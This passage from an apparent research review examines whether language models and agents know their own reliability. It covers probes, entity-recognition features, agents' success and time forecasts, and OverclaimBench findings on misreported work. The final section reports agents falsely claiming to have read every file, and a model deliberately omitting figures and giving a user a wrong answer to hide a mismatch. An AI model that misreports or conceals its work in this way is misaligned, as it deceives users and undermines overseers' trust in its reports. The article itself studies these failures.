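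The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, probes were trained to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question. The others used the activations of a different model that had read the same question. All the probes learned from the same record of right and wrong answers, so only the activations differed.

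Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests Gemma's activations were more informative in general.

Pairs of models had the same result, both right or both wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A simple example shows how this can hide self-knowledge. Suppose each model has a private signal that correctly predicts its own success 70% of the time. If two models agree on 80% of questions, one model's signal correctly predicts the other's success on

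$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%$$

of questions. The model's own signal is only 8 points better, and an outside model that is slightly better at judging difficulty could cancel this out. On the questions where the two models differ, though, a signal that is right about its own model 70% of the time is right about the other only 30% of the time. The gap grows to 40 points.

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions but tested them on only these cases. A model's own activations now gave a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but no advantage in mathematics.

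The advantage on facts is usually reported as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that it closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

The actual gains in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the analysis that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the gains for the three original models range from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over each model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). At the best single layer, the gains were 0.03 to 0.08. The averages imply that probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had expected low scores, because models tend to differ on questions at the edge of what they know.

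Half of the 40-point gap in this example arises because the other model's signal does worse than a coin toss on these questions. Choosing questions on which models differ is a good way to find out whether private signals exist, but it exaggerates how useful they are.

Still, the pattern of results makes sense. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it stored in training, which another model has no access to. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, which is consistent with a signal that appears as the model retrieves stored facts. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to any model. However, the probes used activations from before the model started working on the problem. While working out the answer, the model could still gain private information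 about whether it will succeed.

Qwen-3-32B had a similar advantage on two of the three factual sets and none on the third, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. Nobody has run this test on the strongest closed models, whose activations aren't visible to outside researchers.

### Explaining a choice

Some better-known evidence for privileged self-knowledge concerns whether a model can predict its own behaviour rather than whether it can predict being right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict behaviour. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even when the second model had trained on records of that behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this advantage was often limited to simple settings.

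Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. The models learned to predict the behaviour recorded in their training data, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

A 2026 study of explanations avoids this problem because it doesn't train the models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements and explain them. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, for example. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

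$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Any sensible explanation might help, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same judgement.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
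| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the advantage remained when the other model was stronger. Some of the advantage may come from access to a written chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too.

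In the table, another model's explanation also produced 88% to 95% as much improvement as the model's own, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. A model can also accurately describe the reasons for its judgement without knowing whether the judgement is correct. Mayne and colleagues measured how well explanations predicted judgements, such as whether a patient was ill, which didn't require knowing if those judgements were correct.

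These results conflict less with those of Blandfort and Pawar than they first seem to. A model that explains a judgement is describing something it has just computed or is about to compute. A model that predicts how often it will give in to users is describing a pattern across many conversations, which Blandfort and Pawar suggest no single run contains. Estimating the chance of getting one particular question right is more like explaining a judgement, so the results on behaviour rates may understate how well a model can do it.

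### Known and unknown names

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism by which a model recognizes that it knows something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other, and found some that distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

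To test whether the models use these features, the researchers altered them and asked 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, decline almost every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" feature's effect made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

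Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to act on a signal that pretraining had already produced. They also found that the "unknown" feature reduces how much later parts of the model attend to the name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts associated with the name.

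The model was much worse at reporting this signal in words. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes". Strengthening the "known" feature increased this leaning only slightly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of connected features leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this response. Claude declines to answer when given an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, because the name doesn't activate those features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

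The same thing can happen without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This is a plausible explanation for some hallucinations, though Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts.

A signal for whether the answer will be right would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that the model had answered. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

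### When a false answer looks like a memory

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. For example, Barack Obama studied in Chicago, and his name often appears near the name of the city in text. A model can use the same association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

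Researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the name of the person or thing in the prompt to the position where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", because it depended on what the model had stored about the name. They called the other errors "unassociated". About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated.

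The table gives the AUROC for telling LLaMA's correct answers from each type of error.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well but were much worse at detecting associated ones. Token probability detected associated errors no better than chance, because the model was about as confident in them as in correct answers.

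Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined the two groups. They labelled errors as associated when they resembled correct answers in one internal respect, so it isn't surprising that other internal measures distinguished them poorly from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but argue that the similarities elsewhere in the model are independent evidence. In any case, most of LLaMA's errors were of the kind that probes can detect.

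Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up, were almost as good as the probes for detecting unassociated errors. Much of what a model's activations reveal about its chance of success may therefore be how famous the subject is. An outside observer can judge that too, so it isn't privileged self-knowledge. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found would then come from differences that fame doesn't explain, such as a fact that one model happened to store and another didn't.

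The difference between the two kinds of error also limits how well a model can learn to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

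Associated errors made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed subjects and 14% of those about the most-viewed. Familiarity is therefore least reliable for predicting errors on well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most.

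## Can agents foresee whether they will complete a task?

Agents usually overestimate their chance of completing a task, and their estimates before and during the work are poor predictors of which tasks they will complete. Estimates at the end of a run are sometimes much better.

### Why many steps are harder to predict than one

An agent may make dozens of decisions in one task, and as King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, a single mistake can affect everything that follows. Small errors in judging its own reliability therefore add up. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task at 99% and at 98% per step is

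$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

On a long task, an agent that overestimates its reliability at each step by one percentage point can overestimate its chance of success by about 25 points. As tasks get longer, real success rates can fall even more steeply than a constant error rate per step would imply. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest version of a set of embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. It completed 41%, 26% and 7% of three progressively longer versions.

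The steps in a real task aren't independent, though, because agents can recover from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that programming agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Agents that operated a computer through its graphical interface usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they had no such checks to confirm a fix. A good forecast must therefore account for mistakes and for the chance that something will reveal them.

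It also matters what the forecast is about. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents to state their confidence, defines the target at step $t$ as

$$c_t \approx P(\text{the task eventually succeeds, given } h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything so far: the prompt, the agent's actions and the results. The alternative would be the chance that the current step is correct, but many tasks have several valid routes, so a single step often has no one correct form.

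Finally, the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran the open model GLM-5.2 on 100 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. It succeeded on 73% of single attempts, but solved 92% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. This randomness limits how well anyone could predict whether an attempt will succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance on half its tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, a forecaster who knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.75.

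### Predicting short programming tasks

The simplest way to test this is with tasks that don't take many steps. Barkan and colleagues did so in their first experiment, using 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the problem in one attempt. In a separate prompt, they had the model write the code.

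Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, and those two families showed no trend in either measure.

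Some of the newer models' overconfidence may come from the set-up. The researchers had switched off hidden reasoning in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the prompt didn't mention this. A model that normally reasons before it writes code might reasonably have predicted better performance than it could achieve without that reasoning. This can't explain the result for the older models, which had no hidden reasoning to switch off.

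### Asking again after every step

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecast to improve as it works, because it learns how hard the task is and how its attempts are going. Their third experiment used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent changes the code of an existing project to fix a reported problem. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which was almost always enough. After each call, the researchers told the agent how many it had used and asked for its chance of eventually succeeding. The instructions said that the agent was being tested on the accuracy of these estimates, not on the repairs. After submitting its work, the agent gave a final estimate.

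The study covered five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models. All ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first.

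The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. It rose because the models quickly gained confidence on repairs they would complete, and it fell because their confidence then gradually rose on repairs they would fail. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when they reviewed their submitted work.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better because they thought training in reasoning would teach a model to notice when it was off course. GPT-5.1 offers the closest comparison because it was tested both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to medium. Its AUROC improved during the work only with reasoning off.

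All these figures depend on how the researchers asked for them. An agent asked for a percentage after every command may just be continuing a series of percentages, each a little higher than the last. Without the interruptions, it might have a different, better indication of trouble.

### Before, during and after

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, 100 repairs chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each repair. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, or after seeing the finished patch. The estimating agents had read-only access, so they couldn't look at test results.

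The table gives the average estimates. Those before the work for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude are calculated from the published overconfidence.

| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

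Before starting work, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish one task from another. All three models were badly overconfident about their finished patches. The AUROC figures show that the estimates were poor predictors of which repairs would succeed.

| Model | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
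| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For each model, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the one made after it, although the forecaster had seen less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a finished patch pays more attention to how plausible the code looks and less to how hard the task is. In one of their examples, the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would need to know an exact internal name used by Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, without being able to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch wrote that its "logic seems sound" and gave it an 82% chance,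 but the patch failed.

The example is persuasive, but the statistics are weak. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Each model's intervals overlap heavily, and at best they barely exclude chance. The difference has the same direction in all three models, but that would happen by chance one time in four. The overconfidence is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but it remains unclear whether it is better to ask before or after the work.

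The agents' confidence fell steadily as they worked, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet", but it fell no further on repairs that were going to fail. At every checkpoint, average confidence on repairs that eventually succeeded was within 5 points of the average on those that failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so stopping its runs when confidence fell would have stopped slightly more of the good ones. By the last checkpoint Claude was underconfident, and seeing the finished patch then raised its average confidence from 17% back to 61%. Gemini's AUROC reached 0.64 from halfway on, so its midway estimates may have held some information, but it solved only 22 tasks.

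These falling estimates seem to contradict the rising ones that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself partway through its work. Kaddour and colleagues asked another agent to inspect an unfinished record, and their prompt told it to look for "signs of confusion". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, using multiple-choice questions, that models rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own earlier messages. The same effect could raise an agent's confidence as its own work accumulates, though neither agent study tested this.

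Kaddour and colleagues used 25 tasks to check whether models favour patches by their own family. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models may have recognized the better work while greatly overestimating its chance of success.

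### Does hunting for bugs add information?

A reviewer who is asked whether a patch is correct may look mainly for reasons to say yes. Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the reviewer to look for bugs first. In one case, a patch failed at its task, which was to make the website Open Library show an extra identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition to a list of fields and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced what happened next, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

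Lower estimates will look better calibrated whenever most patches fail, even if the reviewer has found no flaws. The prompt adds information only if it lowers confidence more on bad patches than on good ones.

With the extra searching, Claude's estimates distinguished good patches from bad ones better, but GPT-5.2-Codex's did not. Gemini's results were similar to Claude's. Its estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Neither model's gain is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The extra searching also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

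The statistical rescaling that calibrated GPT-5.2-Codex better than the bug-hunting prompt did is called Platt scaling. It turns an original score $s$ into a new probability using two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted to known outcomes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

As long as $b$ is positive, the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. When the original score is only weakly related to the outcome, the fitted $b$ will be small and nearly every corrected estimate will be close to the overall success rate of 35%. Like Model B's estimates, these are well calibrated but of little use for choosing which patches to check. Fitting the formula also requires a record of outcomes on similar work, which the bug-hunting prompt doesn't need.

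King and colleagues propose having a model break the claim "the agent completed its task" into narrower claims, such as "the bug is fixed" and "nothing else broke". The model rates each claim against evidence in the agent's record, and the final estimate is the product of the ratings. Multiplying necessarily lowers confidence, so five claims rated 90% each give an estimate of 59%.

GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed runs from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on problems chosen to be fairly hard. The baseline was simply asking for an overall estimate.

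| Tasks | Runs that succeeded | ECE, simple question | ECE, separate claims | AUROC, simple question | AUROC, separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 39% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench) | 49% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With Sol as the reviewer, the separate claims improved AUROC on all three sets, so they did more than lower its estimates. With a smaller open model, Qwen-3.8 27B, ECE improved even more, but AUROC hardly changed on two sets and fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on the software repairs. That model benefited mostly from lower estimates. The experiment shows that a model from mid-2026 can read the full record of an agent's run and still do little better than chance when asked the simple question. It doesn't measure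 Sol's self-knowledge, because Sol was judging other models' work.

### When the last step tells the most

Results are more encouraging for agents that search the web for an answer, at least once they have finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on 646 difficult questions, with eight attempts at each. The agents could search and read web pages, and stated their confidence with every action.

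At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, its AUROC was about 0.60, and no measure based on token probabilities did better. Even 90% of the way through, every measure was below 0.70. An agent can see from the start how hard a question looks, so most of the rise probably comes from what the agent found during the search rather than from recognizing hard questions.

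The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70%. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and by the time it combined the clues, its confidence had dropped to 55%. The combined search led to the correct answer, Francis Bartels. The agent's confidence was lowest just before it found him because it reflected the line of search it was pursuing, not its ability to find another one.

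On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence was weakly correlated with success (below 0.15) in the five steps before the last change, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it. This fits the explanation, though the same pattern would appear if agents stop changing direction once they have found good evidence.

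In programming, by contrast, a command can alter files and make it difficult to start again. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on 89 terminal tasks, where changes of direction were much rarer. AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through the tasks and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

Those final figures are far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches, so programming isn't always hard to judge. One likely reason for the gap is that Li and colleagues asked the agent that had done the work and had been able to run its own commands, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read. The tasks may also matter, because a patch to a large project can fail a hidden test for a reason that the agent's own work doesn't reveal.

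Even estimates that separated successes from failures well could be too high. In the web searches, average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. Average confidence was still 65% at the end. A user could use the final estimates to decide which answers to check first, but would need to correct them before reading them as probabilities.

### Newer models

The models in the two most detailed studies of software repair are about a year old or older. There is less evidence on newer models, but some are still overconfident before they start a task. Suvarna and colleagues asked GLM-5.2 to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. Its average estimate was 13 percentage points too high on the 100 terminal tasks mentioned above and 15 points too high on a harder set of 89. Two much smaller models were further off. The study doesn't report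 AUROC, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 tended to give lower estimates for the tasks it failed.

Two closed models reported confidence quite differently in Sánchez's test of questions about financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. When the evidence was buried among irrelevant documents, it was right on 72 of the 81 answers with at least 90% confidence and 23 of the 37 with less. Treating answers in the same confidence band as ties gives an AUROC of about 0.70, though this figure rests on only 23 wrong answers. So Fable 5's confidence did carry some information about whether it was right, despite Sánchez's general conclusion that models were as confident when wrong as when right.

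In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own work. The task was to rebuild a program using only its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. The true score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed, so the agents were estimating quality rather than their chance of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and their estimates had little relation to the true scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the tests.

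Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. This may be less of a change than it seems, because its programs passed about 97% of the tests, which left little room to guess too high. Opus 5 and Sol both did badly on a rebuild of the programming language PHP, where they guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. The wording of the question also changed. The researchers had told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to estimate the score from their "own sense of effort", which might lead an agent that had worked hard to give a high number. They asked the newer models only how well they had done.

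### How long will it take?

The main experiments in *AgentTime* included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but tested predictions of how long a task would take, not whether the agent would complete it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes it would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research. In a separate session with no time limit, they measured how long the agent actually took.

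The "typical miss" in the table is an average of the factor by which forecasts were wrong, in either direction. For example, a forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute run and a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute run both miss by a factor of 3. The last column is the average of the forecast divided by the true time, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss | Average overestimate |
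|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times | 3 times |

People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The agents' forecasts did grow roughly in proportion to the true times. Much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate, which a user could reduce by dividing its forecasts by three. The rest is harder to correct, and some of it is outside the agent's control, because the time also depends on how fast the developer's computers are running the model and can vary from one attempt to the next.

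In a preliminary study of program rebuilding, two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were worse at predicting how long they would take. Both forecast around an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. The newer agents' forecasts tracked task length much more closely, but those agents also faced a far wider range of tasks, which makes long and short ones easier to tell apart.

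After working on a task, agents could usually say how long it had taken, because the record contained clues such as file dates and the running times of tests. Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7%. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6, so the accurate estimates came mostly from the clues. A clock also helps an agent work for a set time. When asked to work for a given period, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, although its forecasts for the same tasks were usually far off.

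Agents therefore tend to overestimate how much work they will do and, in the other studies, how successful they will be. Stopping too early could cause both errors. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work about 16 times longer on the same tasks, it worked about 12 times longer, but its score improved on only 23% of them. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because tasks that Astra had already solved in the shorter run had no room to improve.

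## Do agents report truthfully what they have done?

Agents often report work that they haven't done. When they review a large set of files, they usually leave some unread and seldom say so. When they fail a task, they often claim to have completed it. These false reports don't always show a lack of self-knowledge, because some come from skipping a check and others contradict evidence that the agent already has.

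### How a report comes to be false

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but the bug is still there. The agent may have run sensible tests, watched them pass and seen no sign of trouble. Its mistaken report is then a failure of self-knowledge, as when an agent overestimates the chance that its finished patch works.

An agent may also give a false report because it skipped a check. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. An employee asked Mythos 5 to monitor a software release, and it reported "no error signal at all". It had searched for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 of another kind built up. A quick search would have corrected the report, so the main fault was incomplete checking rather than poor self-knowledge.

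An agent can also report something that its own evidence contradicts. Anthropic found a clear case while monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5. For a multiple-choice question, the model had calculated a net working capital of 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It guessed which option the answer key contained, and noted in its reasoning that showing the liabilities would expose the mismatch. It wrote, "So I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total," and then told the user that the subtraction gave about $3,600. Better self-knowledge wouldn't have prevented this, because the model already had the right figure.

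When an agent overclaims about its own actions, for example by reporting tests that never ran, the text it is working from normally includes a record of what it did. The agent therefore usually had evidence against the claim, but it may not have used that evidence when it wrote the report.

### Reviews with unread files

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work. In each of its five tasks, an agent has to write a one-page brief based on many files. The tasks range from a security audit of 100 code files to a work plan for a software team based on 519 documents. The researchers asked agents to report how they had scoped the review and gave them no reason to hide anything. Each of the closed models can take in all the files for a task at once.

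Eight closed models ran in their developers' command-line programs, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs.

Software checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had read. It used a lenient criterion, counting a whole file as read if a single line found in no other file had reached the model, even through a keyword search. For runs with unread files, Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of those files.

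Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention that it had left anything unread. Smyth and colleagues count both kinds of report as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Misleading reports, among those runs | Explicit false claims, among those runs |
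|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 52% |
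| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |

The three GPT-5.6 models disclosed the gap in only 14 of their 219 incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 disclosed it in 25 of 61, the best rate of any model, but explicitly claimed a complete review in the other 36. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim and mostly did not mention the gap.

Explicit false claims are firmer evidence of untruthful reporting than omissions, which can be open to interpretation. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 files of mathematical proofs in full when it had opened only one, which leaves no room for a charitable reading.

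Models can accurately report how much they have read. In another review of the same proofs, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, broke that number down by folder and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap in its report. But when the same model reviewed a payments service, it claimed to have read all 221 files, "not a sample", after opening 175.

The judge assessed each incomplete review eight more times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap. Consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, but the judge had a list of the unread files and only had to decide what the report claimed.

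The rates apply to large reviews in which reading everything takes persistence, not to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks largely by trying them on Claude Opus models, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims.

### When other agents do the reading

Some agents can hand part of a job to subagents, which are separate copies of a model that do that part and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested three Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models in 1,200 further runs, half with subagents forbidden and half with them required. The last row in the table is calculated from the two above it.

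| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made agents more thorough, so a user was less likely to get a misleading report. But when agents still left a review incomplete, they were less likely to disclose this than they were without delegation. This change came from the Claude models, whose share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT-5.6 models' share was above 90% with and without delegation.

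One possible reason is that the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to overlook. Another is that the agent writing the report may see only its subagents' summaries, while the benchmark combines all their records, so some of these false claims may come from repeating a subagent's claims without checking them. Anthropic had preliminary evidence that Opus 5 does this.

### What the reader of the report misses

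The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a billing service that stores and returns full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

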